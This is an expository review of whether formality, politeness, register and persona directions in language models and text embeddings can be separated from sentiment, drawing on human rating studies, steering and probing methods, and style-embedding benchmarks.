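# Style, register and formality directions in language models, and how far they separate from sentiment

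## Style, register and sentiment, and four ways they could be independent

As a large language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the text's manner (is it formal, polite, technical?) and attitude (does it praise or condemn?). Often a single direction in the space of those numbers tracks a single property, and pushing the model along that direction changes the property in its output. The push may also change a second property unintentionally. For example, a developer who makes a customer-service chatbot more casual may find that it has also become more enthusiastic about the product. Whether that happens depends on how separate the style directions are from the sentiment direction.

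### The vocabulary

Style is how a writer says something, as opposed to what is said. "Come and sit!" and "Please consider taking a seat" make the same invitation in two styles. Both examples come from *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), a survey of software that rewrites text from one style into another.

Register is the variety of language used in a particular situation. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad point out that people end conversations with "ok, see ya later", but almost nobody would end a textbook that way. They describe a register by its situation, the words and structures common in it, and the function that connects the two. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because the speakers are interacting directly. A technical register belongs to a profession, so a cardiologist writes "myocardial infarction"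 where a neighbour says "heart attack".

Formality, the scale from casual to formal wording and grammar, is one dimension of register. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) illustrates it with "His work was impressive and worthy of appreciation" and "His work was damn good". Both praise the work, but the first is more formal. People find it easier to compare the formality of two sentences than to judge one alone. "How are you?" is plainly more formal than "What's up?", but it is less clear whether "How are you?" is formal on its own.

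Politeness is wording that respects the other person's feelings and freedom to refuse, as in "Could you please send me the data?" rather than "Send me the data!" Formal wording is often polite, but "Remit the outstanding balance by Friday" is formal and leaves no room to refuse. Casual wording can also be polite, as in "hey, could you send me that file? no rush".

A persona voice is the way of writing that goes with a character or role. Troiano and colleagues reproduce examples in which a sweet speaker calls a sandwich "lovely", a dramatic one exclaims "My goodness!", and an optimist promises that the food "will taste positively wonderful". They use "persona" for an author's own stable traits, such as age or background, which show in the text unintentionally. In work on language models, a persona is more often a role that a developer or user assigns. Some roles imply an attitude, and it is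 hard to see how an optimist's voice, for instance, could stay neutral.

Sentiment polarity, or sentiment for short, is whether a text expresses a positive or negative evaluation. The evaluation is always of something, such as the book in "The book was awful". Formality has no such target because it concerns the relationship between writer and reader.

One message about a laptop repair shows that a writer can vary formality and sentiment separately:

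| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The technician repaired my laptop within two days, and I am very satisfied with the result. | The technician repaired my laptop within two days, and I am very dissatisfied with the result. |
| Casual | they fixed my laptop in two days, so happy with it!! | they fixed my laptop in two days, so fed up with it!! |

The table shows only that neither property determines the other, and its formal and casual examples don't match perfectly in sentiment. Many readers would hear more feeling in "so happy with it!!" than in "very satisfied". Anyone who assembles thousands of formal and casual pairs faces the same difficulty with each pair. If the casual texts are slightly warmer on average, warmth becomes a confound, a second property that differs between two sets of texts meant to differ in only one.

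### Is sentiment a style?

Engineers have often treated sentiment as a kind of style. In text style transfer, a program changes one attribute of a text while keeping its content. The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) names sentiment and formality as two of the field's most popular benchmarks, but says it is arguable whether sentiment is a style. Other researchers define it as one. *style definitions*, Anna Wegmann's list of usages from research papers, quotes a paper on separating style from content: "we consider the sentiment of a sentence as the style."

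Jin and colleagues trace the habit of counting sentiment as style to a definition that starts from data. Given two collections of text, such as good reviews and bad reviews, it treats whatever stays constant between them as content and whatever varies as style. This is practical for sentiment because customers attach star ratings to their reviews, so the labels cost nothing, and the standard collection of Yelp reviews supplies at least 250,000 sentences of each polarity. But for formality, researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite about 50,000 informal sentences by hand. Jin and colleagues also count sentiment as style, yet their table of tasks puts formality and politeness under "style features" and sentiment under "content preferences", next to topic and politics.

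The data-driven definition makes it hard to tell whether formality and sentiment are separate. If the formal half of a collection also happens to be more favourable, then under this definition the favourable tone is part of the formal style, and there is no error to detect. Directions computed by comparing two sets of texts have the same problem.

Linguists draw these lines differently, and they don't all agree with one another. Biber and Conrad reserve "style" for features that reflect aesthetic preference, typically that of an author or a period, and assign features that serve a situation to register. On this basis, Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, place formality closer to register than to style, and sentiment closer to content. By that strict definition, neither of the two popular style transfer benchmarks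 is about style. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, also complains that many researchers in language processing use "register" interchangeably with "genre" and "text type".

*A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* (Wegmann, Aggazzotti et al., 2026) more accommodatingly defines a linguistic style as distinctive patterns in vocabulary, grammar, spelling and so on, for whatever the researcher is studying, such as a person, a group or a register. These patterns "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning." Formality fits this definition but sentiment does not, and the survey notes that several categories in one large collection of style data, including sentiment, "would not be considered style in linguistics". Three of the survey's contributors later used the definition in *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark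 for text embeddings, and warned that style and content might not be fully disjoint.

The linguists have the stronger argument. Troiano and colleagues compare "this restaurant has awesome pizza" with "this restaurant has awful pizza" and observe that the two sentences seem stylistically identical. The sentences differ in what they claim. Another of their examples of sentiment transfer changes the content even more, turning a complaint about "very very rude workers" into praise for an "awesome staff". (They still call sentiment a style for convenience, because so many papers do.) Wegmann and colleagues recount an old test from sociolinguistics that supports the same view. Under this test, two phrasings have the same referential meaning if they are true in exactly the same situations. The formal and casual versions of the laptop message come close to passing, but the satisfied and dissatisfied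 versions fail.

The test gives no clear result when the evaluation lies almost wholly in the choice of word. "Thrifty" and "stingy", for example, can describe the same spending habits. Such cases are a small part of sentiment, but they matter here because a writer makes a text more formal largely by choosing among near-synonyms, which differ in connotation. A change of style could therefore change the sentiment without changing any facts.

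Whether formality and sentiment separate is an empirical question whatever one calls them, but the definition of style affects how to read the evidence. When a paper defines style as sentiment and reports that it has separated "style" from content, the result is about sentiment and topic, not formality. A paper that separates formality from topic doesn't test whether formality also separates from sentiment.

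### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector for each token, the activation:

h = (h₁, h₂, …, h_d)

In large models, d is in the thousands. Researchers can make a text embedding, a single vector for a whole text, by averaging the token vectors or keeping only the last one. Rivera Soto and colleagues keep the last one for models that predict the next word, because only that vector is computed from the full text. They average the vectors for models trained to fill in gaps.

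A direction is a vector in the same space along which some property varies. The idea is older than neural language models. In the 1980s Biber counted dozens of grammatical features in each text, treated the counts as coordinates, and looked for the main lines along which texts differ; one of them, in Argamon's summary, runs from "involved" to "informational" writing. With activations the individual coordinates mean nothing obvious, so researchers usually start from examples. The simplest recipe is the difference of means:

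v = (average h over formal texts) − (average h over casual texts)

The product h·v then scores how formal a new text is. The same subtraction, applied to texts written in a role and texts written out of it, gives a persona vector.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activation. The model itself stays frozen; only the weights w and the offset b are fitted:

probability that the text is formal = σ(w·h + b)

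Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but Wegmann and colleagues caution that researchers are still unsure how to interpret that accuracy. A good score shows that the information is present in the activation, though the model may not use it when generating text.

Steering goes from observation to intervention. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

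h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the text towards formal language, and a negative α pushes it towards casual language. If α is too small, the text doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. A side effect is any change in a property that the researcher did not intend to change.

Difference of means and probes both require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from a long list of learned directions while using only a few at a time:

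h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a feature direction and each fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and then give it a name, such as "slang". Training the SAE doesn't require matched formal and casual texts, which removes one source of confounding. But the name is a guess, and a feature named "slang" may respond only to rude slang.

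### Four senses of independence

Two properties are statistically independent in a body of text if knowing one gives no help in guessing the other. For formality and sentiment this means

P(positive | formal) = P(positive | casual)

This is a property of a collection of texts, so it can hold in one collection and not in another. The four laptop messages have it because they were written that way. Real correspondence may not, if people thank their friends casually and complain to their landlords formally. Biber and Conrad note that speakers in conversation are free to express their feelings and opinions, whereas a news reporter's own feelings are normally irrelevant. Registers therefore differ in how much evaluation they contain, favourable or not, which is some reason to doubt that register and sentiment are independent in real texts.

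Geometric independence concerns the directions inside the model. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (v_formality · v_sentiment) / (|v_formality| |v_sentiment|)

The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. A value near zero means less in high dimensions, because random directions are almost perpendicular anyway. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/64, or 0.016, so even a measured cosine of 0.2 is more than ten times larger.

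One way to test readout independence is to train a sentiment probe on formal reviews and apply it to casual ones that are equally positive or negative. The probe can fail by making more mistakes on the casual reviews. It can also rank them correctly among themselves but score them all as slightly more positive than their formal counterparts. Accuracy may not reveal this second failure, so the scores need checking too.

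Two properties are causally independent if changing one does not change the other. To test this, researchers steer a model's formality and score its output for both formality and sentiment, using a classifier, human raters or an LLM judge (a second language model that grades the text).

These can come apart, as a toy model with only two numbers in each activation shows. Let the formality direction be (1, 0) and the sentiment direction (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. A text with formality F and sentiment S has the activation

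h = (F + 0.6S, 0.8S)

A probe that uses only the second number recovers the sentiment exactly, however formal the text is, and steering along (1, 0) does not change that number. If the later layers also read sentiment from the second number alone, then formality and sentiment are independent in the readout and causal senses, and the geometric test has wrongly indicated that they are dependent.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Make the directions perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and take a text of neutral formality, 0, and sentiment 0.8. Now suppose that the later layers choose evaluative words according to

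sentiment − 0.5 × formality

as they might if the training data had been full of formal writers who praise with restraint. Raising formality by 2 leaves the sentiment coordinate at 0.8, and a probe at this layer still reports clear praise. The words that come out follow 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is faint criticism. The cosine is exactly zero, the probe works perfectly, and the steering has still changed the sentiment.

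Statistical dependence is an equally poor guide to the causal question. A model trained on mail in which nearly every formal letter is a complaint might still be able to write a formal thank-you letter if it had learned formality and sentiment separately. Correlation in the training text makes the model more likely to link the two but does not guarantee that it will.

The causal test therefore matters most for someone who wants a more casual chatbot with unchanged opinions, and a small cosine is weak evidence that the opinions will stay the same. The causal test also has the fewest direct results, because few researchers who steer formality have scored the sentiment of the resulting text.

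## How formality, politeness and sentiment vary together in human writing

Ratings of human-written text show how strongly formality, politeness and sentiment correlate in the kind of writing a language model learns from. They can show whether these attributes are statistically independent, but not what happens when someone steers the model.

Correlations range from −1 to 1. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other would capture, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and only about 2% for a correlation of 0.14.

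### Warm politeness and distant politeness

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built the standard theory of politeness in the 1970s and 1980s on two social wants: other people's approval, and freedom from their demands. Positive politeness serves the first want with thanks, compliments and friendliness. Negative politeness serves the second by keeping a distance, with hedges, apologies and indirect requests. (The names have nothing to do with positive and negative sentiment.)

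The theory suggests that politeness should overlap with sentiment more than formality does. A compliment is polite because it is favourable. "Would you mind moving your car?" is also polite, but it evaluates nothing and keeps a distance from the listener, much as formal writing does. So politeness should overlap with sentiment when it is warm and with formality when it is distant.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected ratings that allow a partial test. Crowd workers scored almost 11,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the question site Stack Exchange, five workers to a request. After adjustment for each worker's habits, the average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7. The researchers then averaged the scores of the Wikipedia requests that contain a given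 marker:

| Marker | Works through | Average politeness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | warmth | 0.87 | "I really appreciate that you've done them." |
| Deference | warmth | 0.78 | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." |
| Positive words | warmth | 0.12 | "This is a great way to deal…" |
| Negative words | lack of warmth | −0.13 | "If you're going to accuse me…" |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | distance | 0.49 | "Could you please say more…" |
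| "Could" or "would" | distance | 0.47 | "Could you…" |
| Apology | distance | 0.36 | "Sorry to bother you" |
| Hedge | distance | 0.14 | "I suggest we start with…" |
| Direct opening | lack of distance | −0.43 | "So can you retrieve it or not?" |

The two strongest markers of politeness, thanks and compliments, are both warm, as the theory would suggest. Positive vocabulary in general is only weakly related to politeness. Requests with positive words score 0.25 higher than requests with negative words, about a third of a standard deviation. Thanks and compliments are aimed at the reader, whereas "great" may describe a source or a method. Politeness therefore overlaps mainly with sentiment towards the person addressed, which a sentiment classifier that ignores the target of an evaluation can't separate from sentiment towards other things. The scores are also simple averages, and polite markers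 tend to occur together, so the 0.87 for gratitude is not the effect of gratitude alone.

If distance is neutral in sentiment, hedging should correlate with neither praise nor criticism. In *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), a collection of labelled statements by public speakers, hedging correlates at −0.012 with positive statements and at zero, to two decimal places, with negative ones. Emphatic wording correlates with both, at 0.191 for positive statements and 0.140 for negative. Emphasis therefore goes with expressing an opinion more than with expressing a favourable one. The exception is technology and business, where emphatic wording correlates at 0.519 with positive statements and at 0.056 with negative ones. In geopolitics, the figures are 0.113 and 0.168, so training data mostly about product launches would contain a very different pattern from training data about geopolitics.

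Hedging is less neutral in sentiment when the listener has a stake in the verdict. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), people used more positive politeness, such as praise, when they rated something more highly, and they tended to use less negative politeness, such as hedging. Someone who likes a friend's poem praises it, and someone who doesn't says it "could perhaps use a little more work". Both are being polite, so a single score that pools the two kinds of politeness can show almost no correlation with sentiment, even though each kind correlates with it in opposite directions. The same problem arises with warmth and politeness directions inside models.

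### Formality against hostility and frustration

In theory, formality is less closely tied to sentiment than politeness is, and human ratings mostly support this. In *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, Pavlick and Tetreault (2016) assembled formality ratings for about 11,000 sentences from news, blogs, emails and the question site Yahoo Answers. They deliberately gave raters only a brief description of formality and told them to follow their instincts. They then trained a program on the Yahoo Answers ratings and used its scores to compare formality with other properties that people had already rated, in debate forum posts and in the requests from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues' politeness dataset.

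Formality correlated only weakly with politeness (0.14), negatively with insult (−0.22) and sarcasm (−0.25), and not significantly with agreement or disagreement. Agreement is the closest of these to sentiment, though it concerns the previous post rather than the topic. These correlations suggest that hostile writers are somewhat more casual, but that people who merely disagree are about as formal as people who agree. There are many exceptions, such as the Wikipedia editor who wrote, formally but impolitely, "I am actually surprised you would even ask such a question".

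The program's errors probably weaken all these correlations. Its scores for forum posts correlated at 0.58 with human ratings. If it did equally well on the requests, and its errors were unrelated to politeness, the true correlation between formality and politeness would still be small, at about 0.14 / 0.58 = 0.24.

The same study has more direct evidence on sentiment, although Pavlick and Tetreault did not collect it for that purpose. One group of features in their program consisted of a sentiment label, a subjectivity score, and counts of hedges, passives and personal pronouns. Used alone, this group predicted human formality ratings with a correlation of roughly 0.2 in each of the four genres. Sentiment was only one of these features, so its own contribution is probably smaller. The sentiment tool was crude and a better one might find a larger effect, but a strong link between favourable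 content and formality would have been hard to miss completely.

Even when formality and sentiment are only weakly linked overall, making a sentence more formal can consistently change the intensity of its sentiment. Pavlick and Tetreault also asked people to rewrite 1,000 informal sentences more formally. One rewriter turned "Lexus cars are awesome!" into "Lexus brand cars are very nice." Both sentences would be labeled positive, but the second is less enthusiastic. In a sample of 100 rewrites, 7% added politeness, which would strengthen the link between formality and politeness in any dataset built from such rewrites.

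The pattern is less clear in emails. Chhaya, Chawla and colleagues (2018), in *Frustrated, Polite or Formal*, had ten people rate each of 960 emails from the energy company Enron for formality, politeness and frustration. Frustration differs from negative sentiment, since a calm email can be harshly critical, but it is one of the closest properties that anyone has rated alongside the other two. The reported correlations are −0.183 between formality and frustration, −0.252 between politeness and frustration, and −0.129 between formality and politeness. Frustration is thus more strongly correlated with politeness than with formality, as Brown and Levinson's theory predicts.

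There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The raters' frustration scale ran from 0 for "not frustrated" down to −2 for "very frustrated", so a negative correlation between formality and frustration would mean that formal emails were more frustrated. Chhaya and colleagues conclude the opposite, which is right only if they reversed the scale before calculating. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) repeats their conclusion without mentioning this problem. The table of correlations also gives two different values for politeness and frustration, −0.252 and −0.129, in cells that should match. Finally, the emails contained little frustration, with average ratings between −0.06 and −0.08 whatever the length of the email.

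The negative correlation between formality and politeness is also odd, because Pavlick and Tetreault found a positive one. Both scores rise with email length, which by itself pushes the correlation upwards. Emails of up to two sentences averaged 0.11 for formality and 0.35 for politeness, while emails of six or more averaged 0.65 and 0.64. Given the reported averages and spreads, the correlation among emails of similar length would have to be about −0.27 to produce the overall figure of −0.129. Enron's employees may really have been friendly in casual notes and curt in formal ones. The table may also contain an error, and the study is a weak basis for any claim about the sign of the correlation.

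### Fifteen styles on the same texts

Kang and Hovy (2019) built *xSLUE*, a benchmark for studying 15 styles together, from humour and sarcasm to the writer's age and education. They count sentiment as a style, but they describe it as tightly coupled to content, and formality and politeness as loosely coupled. For most styles they reused existing collections: movie reviews for sentiment, the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange requests for politeness, and GYAFC for formality, in which crowd workers rewrote informal sentences from Yahoo Answers.

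Separate collections can't show how styles combine, so Kang and Hovy also had crowd workers label a shared set of 500 texts for all 15 styles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.81 for sentiment, 0.75 for politeness and 0.48 for formality. People may still share an idea of formality despite this low figure. Pavlick and Tetreault, using a different measure, found agreement of 0.83 on emails and 0.39 on news, where most sentences are similarly formal and raters have fewer clear differences to agree on. Chhaya and colleagues' raters agreed more on formality (0.73) than on politeness (0.64).

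The shared set has human labels for formality and sentiment on the same texts, so a researcher could correlate the two directly. For their published correlations, Kang and Hovy instead trained a classifier for each style on its own collection, ran all the classifiers on a million tweets, and correlated the predictions. The correlation was 0.58 between politeness and positive sentiment and 0.63 between impoliteness and negative sentiment, compared with 0.21 and 0.17 for the two mixed pairings.

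This is the strongest apparent evidence that politeness and sentiment go together, but it is weaker than it looks. If a classifier's "impolite" score is one minus its "polite" score, ordinary correlations of the two with positive sentiment must be equal and opposite, yet all four values here are positive. Kang and Hovy's calculation includes an extra step based on distances between scores, so it is safer to use the values to rank the correlations than to judge their size. Two classifiers can also agree because they respond to the same word. If "thanks" raises both the politeness score and the sentiment score, their predictions will correlate even on tweets that a reader would find sarcastic. Kang and Hovy warn readers not to trust the classifiers, and cite an absurd result, a high correlation between writers under 12 and writers of 75 or over.

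*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a near-zero correlation (−0.043) between sentiment and politeness markers in responses from preference data, where somebody has chosen between two answers. It counts markers in these responses rather than using human ratings of tweets, and such counts may mix warm politeness with distant politeness. These differences explain at least part of the gap between 0.58 and −0.043, so neither number is a general measure of the correlation between politeness and sentiment.

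Kang and Hovy also tested how styles combine by generating text with two styles at once. Impoliteness conflicted with positive sentiment, and contradictory pairs like this one tended to produce less appropriate text. People do combine the two, as when friends swear at each other affectionately, but only in particular situations. Kang and Hovy describe a related problem, which they call style drift, in which making a text more impolite tends to make it more offensive too. Their test covers politeness and sentiment, but it doesn't show whether formality would conflict with positive or negative sentiment.

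### Why formality classifiers fail on new texts

The shared set also shows how well each classifier works on unfamiliar text. Kang and Hovy scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. The formality classifier scored about 89 on GYAFC and about 35 on the shared set. The sentiment classifier's score fell less, from about 97 to between 80 and 85.

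Part of the fall in the formality score may come from the labels, so the results don't establish that sentiment is a stable property of text and formality is not. GYAFC has two labels, formal and informal, in equal numbers, whereas the workers who labelled the shared set could also answer "neutral". If the score averages over three labels, a classifier that never answers "neutral" gets zero for that label and cannot exceed 67 overall. The sentiment scores were 80 or more, so this limit did not apply to them.

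Uneven proportions of labels can distort scores just as much. In an early version of the benchmark, with 200 shared texts, the politeness classifier labeled about 84% of a set of tweets correctly, yet its F1 was only 45.6. A program that gave every tweet the same label, with the same accuracy, would get almost the same F1. In that version, the formality classifier scored 64 on texts from the benchmark's own collections and 56 on tweets, while the sentiment classifier scored 88 and 71. Formality still scored lower than sentiment, but by much less than in the 500-text comparison.

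The "formal" label in GYAFC is also a problem, because crowd workers only had to make each sentence more formal than the original. A classifier trained on the dataset has mostly learned to tell tidy sentences from untidy ones. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional classifier on the sentences labelled formal, and it accepted 91.1% of them. When they gave 1,000 of these sentences to GPT-4o with a strict definition based on hedging, passives and nouns in place of verbs, only 98 passed. That definition is narrow, and many readers would accept a plain, correct sentence as formal. Still, human raters had given the formal rewrites an average of just 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3.

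Spelling strongly affects how formal a tweet seems. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), people gave tweets with conventional spelling an average formality rating of 66.2, compared with 22.0 for tweets with unconventional spelling. Formality also correlated at 0.69 with how careful the writer seemed, far above its correlation with politeness in either of the earlier studies. Because spelling can change without changing a tweet's sentiment, this part of formality should be easy to separate from sentiment. Word choice is harder to separate, as the Lexus example shows.

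Standards of formality also differ between genres. When Pavlick and Tetreault trained their program on news and tested it on Yahoo Answers, its correlation with human ratings was 0.23 lower than when they trained it on Yahoo Answers. When they trained it on Yahoo Answers and tested it on news, the loss was only 0.06, perhaps because Yahoo Answers contains a wider range of formality. A formality direction computed from one collection may also transfer poorly to other genres. A direction computed from GYAFC may represent spelling, capital letters and exclamation marks more than the register of a legal brief. A finding that it does not affect sentiment would then apply only to those surface features.

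## Whether text embeddings separate style from content and sentiment

Human ratings show which properties go together in writing, but not how a model represents them. Text embeddings are a simple place to start because each word or text has just one vector, so researchers can check whether texts in the same style have similar vectors. These checks show what someone can read from a vector, but they don't test what steering would do. Most examine whether style can be separated from topic, and only a few results directly concern sentiment.

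### A formality dimension from five pairs of words

Researchers were computing directions from word vectors well before they did so from the activations of chatbots. The usual method starts with seed pairs, words that contrast in the property of interest. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, used five pairs for formality, with the less formal word first: winner/recipient, terrible/disastrous, membership/affiliation, highest/paramount and test/verify. Their formality dimension d is the average of the five differences (more formal word minus less formal), and any other word with vector a gets the score

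formality = (a · d) / |d|

They then checked how often the dimension put two words in the same order as human raters did, which would happen about 50% of the time by guessing. With GloVe, an older kind of word vector, the dimension matched the raters on 73% of pairs for formality and 74% for complexity (simple against difficult words). They also used vectors from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to fill in gaps in text. BERT's vectors gave 64% for formality and 69% for complexity, and RoBERTa's gave 67% and 74%. Ranking words by how often people use them gives 63% for formality, only one point below BERT, and 65% for complexity.

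The choice of seeds also determines how much sentiment the dimension contains. "Terrible" and "disastrous" are both very negative, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels their sentiment. "Winner" is favourable and "recipient" is neutral, so subtracting "winner" from "recipient" leaves some negative sentiment. If "winner" scores 1 for sentiment, "recipient" scores 0, and the other four pairs match exactly, the average difference has a sentiment component of −0.2, and favourable words will seem slightly less formal than they are. Adding more pairs reduces this error only if the new pairs don't lean the same way. Erk and Apidianaki chose pairs on which raters agreed about formality and did not test the result for sentiment. The dimension could easily have an error of this size and still reach 73% accuracy.

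They also tried fitting a dimension directly to the human ratings, without seeds. It ordered only 52% to 53% of pairs correctly on formality. In a related experiment on properties such as the size of animals, the fitted dimensions matched their training ratings perfectly, even after the researchers scrambled the ratings. With hundreds of coordinates and only about 50 words, some direction will fit almost any set of ratings. Researchers therefore have to test both directions and probes on new examples.

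*Aff2Vec* (2018) added human ratings of emotion to word vectors and tested the enriched vectors on formality and politeness. This kind of test can show whether emotion helps to predict formality, but not whether formality can be predicted without it.

### Crossing style with topic

Whole texts are harder to control than words, because style and topic usually change together. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) addressed this with two French books in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in dozens of styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* covers many news events in one ironic style. They took 73 texts from each book and had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's texts in Queneau's styles. This gave four groups, covering every combination of constant or varied topic with constant or varied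 style.

Icard and colleagues mainly measured how far each group's embeddings spread from their centre. They predicted that varying either topic or style would increase the spread, and that topic would matter more. As a preliminary check, they had an algorithm sort the embeddings into four clusters without seeing the labels. For mistral-embed, one of the best models, the clusters matched the groups with a score of 0.85 in French and 0.75 in English, where 1 is perfect. Two of the groups tell the same bus story, so topic alone can't explain the match. But humans wrote two of the groups and GPT-4o wrote the other two, and the clusters may partly reflect that. Sentiment also didn't vary separately from style, since irony is part of Fénéon's style.

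### Matching texts by style

Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, devised a tighter test in which topic is no help. Each item has two pairs of paraphrases, as in this example:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Are you one of their fans?" | "Oh, and also, that young physician got an unflattering haircut." |
| Informal | "r u a fan of them or something?" | "Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut." |

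The task is to match each haircut sentence to the fan question in the same style. A program embeds all four sentences and measures the similarity between each question and each haircut sentence. It then calculates an error for each of the two possible matchings:

error = (1 − similarity of one match)² + (1 − similarity of the other match)²

Suppose the two formal sentences have a similarity of 0.8, the two informal ones 0.7, and the mixed pairs 0.6 and 0.5. The error of a matching is the sum of the squared differences between its similarities and 1. This is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 for the correct matching and 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 for the wrong one, so the program chooses correctly. BERT, with no training on style, got 82% of the formality items right, compared with 50% for guessing.

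In this version, every comparison is between a question about fans and a remark about a haircut, so topic neither helps nor hurts. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) made topic misleading. In this example, the task would be to choose which of two sentences shares the style of "Are you one of their fans?" The correct answer is the formal haircut sentence, and the distractor is "r u a fan of them or something?", which has the same meaning but the wrong style.

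RoBERTa's score on formality fell from 83% in the original task to 9% with the distractor. (In the 2021 study it scored only 63% on the original task, so the results seem to depend on details of the setup.) RoBERTa could not have scored 83% unless its vectors contained information about formality, but content has a much larger effect on the similarity between two whole vectors. The vectors could therefore still have a usable formality direction despite the low score with the distractor.

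Wegmann and colleagues then trained an embedding to give style more weight. Each training example had a Reddit post, a second post by the same author, and a third by someone else in the same conversation as the first. Training pulled the first two together and pushed the third away. Because the third post was usually on the same topic as the first, topic was a poor guide to authorship. The embedding scored 69% on formality with the distractor, but only 24% on simple versus complex wording and 4% on contractions such as "it's", which change too little of a sentence to outweigh the shared content.

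### Sentiment in the matching test

The distractor is a paraphrase, so it usually shares the starting sentence's opinion as well as its topic. An embedding that only sorted texts into praise and criticism would often choose the distractor and fail, so the test penalises reliance on sentiment.

The test doesn't control for changes in feeling that come with changes in formality. In the example, a "bad" haircut becomes an "unflattering" one, which is gentler, and "or something" makes the informal question slightly dismissive. If informal sentences are blunter throughout the dataset, an embedding could do well by matching bluntness. Wegmann and Nguyen noticed that certainty can also change with formality. "He's supposed to be in jail!" is more decisive as well as less formal than "I understood he was still supposed to be incarcerated." They had crowd workers check the items and dropped those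 that most workers got wrong, but this removes only the confounds that confuse people.

Automatic rewriting can change sentiment even more. For a newer dataset, Rivera Soto and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 rewrite tweets and text messages in progressively more formal language. In their example, "Lol your always so convincing." eventually becomes "You are consistently persuasive." Many readers would take the original as sarcasm and the final version as a compliment.

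The matching test has no items that directly test formality against sentiment. Such an item could start with the formal message from the satisfied laptop customer and offer two possible matches about the same repair, a formal complaint and a casual thank-you. If an embedding gave formality more weight than sentiment, the complaint would be the closer match.

### Training on synthetic pairs

Posts by the same author only roughly approximate texts in the same style. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses sentence pairs written by GPT-4. For each of 40 features, such as formal tone or active voice, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs in which one sentence had the feature and the other had less of it or none. The prompt specified a topic, length, tense and point of view, and said that the two sentences should give the same information and differ only subtly. Human annotators agreed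 with the intended labels 92% of the time.

The researchers then built training examples from these pairs. For active voice, an example might contain an active sentence about a handbag, an active sentence about tropical diseases, and a passive version of the handbag sentence. Training moves the embeddings of the two active sentences closer together and pushes the passive one away, even though it has the same content as the first. The researchers trained the final StyleDistance model on an equal mix of these examples and the Reddit examples from Wegmann and colleagues.

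STEB, the benchmark from Rivera Soto and colleagues, shows how well this works. It covers 40 models and 96 datasets in 7 languages. One of its tasks, order alignment, extends the matching test to more datasets and to longer sequences of texts. The table gives scores out of 100 for order alignment with a distractor, for finding other texts by the same author, and for probes that predict grammatical features such as the number of verbs:

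| Model | Order alignment | Finding the author | Grammatical probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 44.0 | 49.6 | 57.9 |
| CISR (the Reddit-trained embedding) | 33.8 | 45.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (general-purpose) | 23.1 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa-base (no style training) | 22.5 | 50.6 | 61.3 |
| LUAR-MUD (trained to recognise authors) | 20.8 | 75.7 | 53.0 |

No model is best at every task. LUAR-MUD is far better than StyleDistance at finding authors, probably because it uses topic, and authors tend to return to the same topics. RoBERTa leads on grammar despite having no training on style. Even StyleDistance gets most order alignment items wrong. It also had an advantage, because its training data overlapped with some of the test data. Without the overlapping datasets, its lead over CISR on content independence shrinks to about 2 points.

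### An embedding that registers formality but not sentiment

StyleDistance's 40 features include "positive sentiment expression", with negative sentiment as its opposite. Rivera Soto and colleagues, who use StyleDistance's pairs in STEB, note that sentiment may not count as style. The feature also fits the training method badly, because praise can't be a paraphrase of criticism.

On held-out sentences from GPT-4, StyleDistance matched positive with positive and negative with negative in 96% of items, and in 100% with a distractor. An embedding meant to be independent of content therefore responds strongly to sentiment. A developer using it to check whether a chatbot had kept its style might mistake a change of opinion for a change of style. The data also doesn't cleanly separate formality from politeness, since Patel and colleagues told their annotators that formal language is "polite, impersonal".

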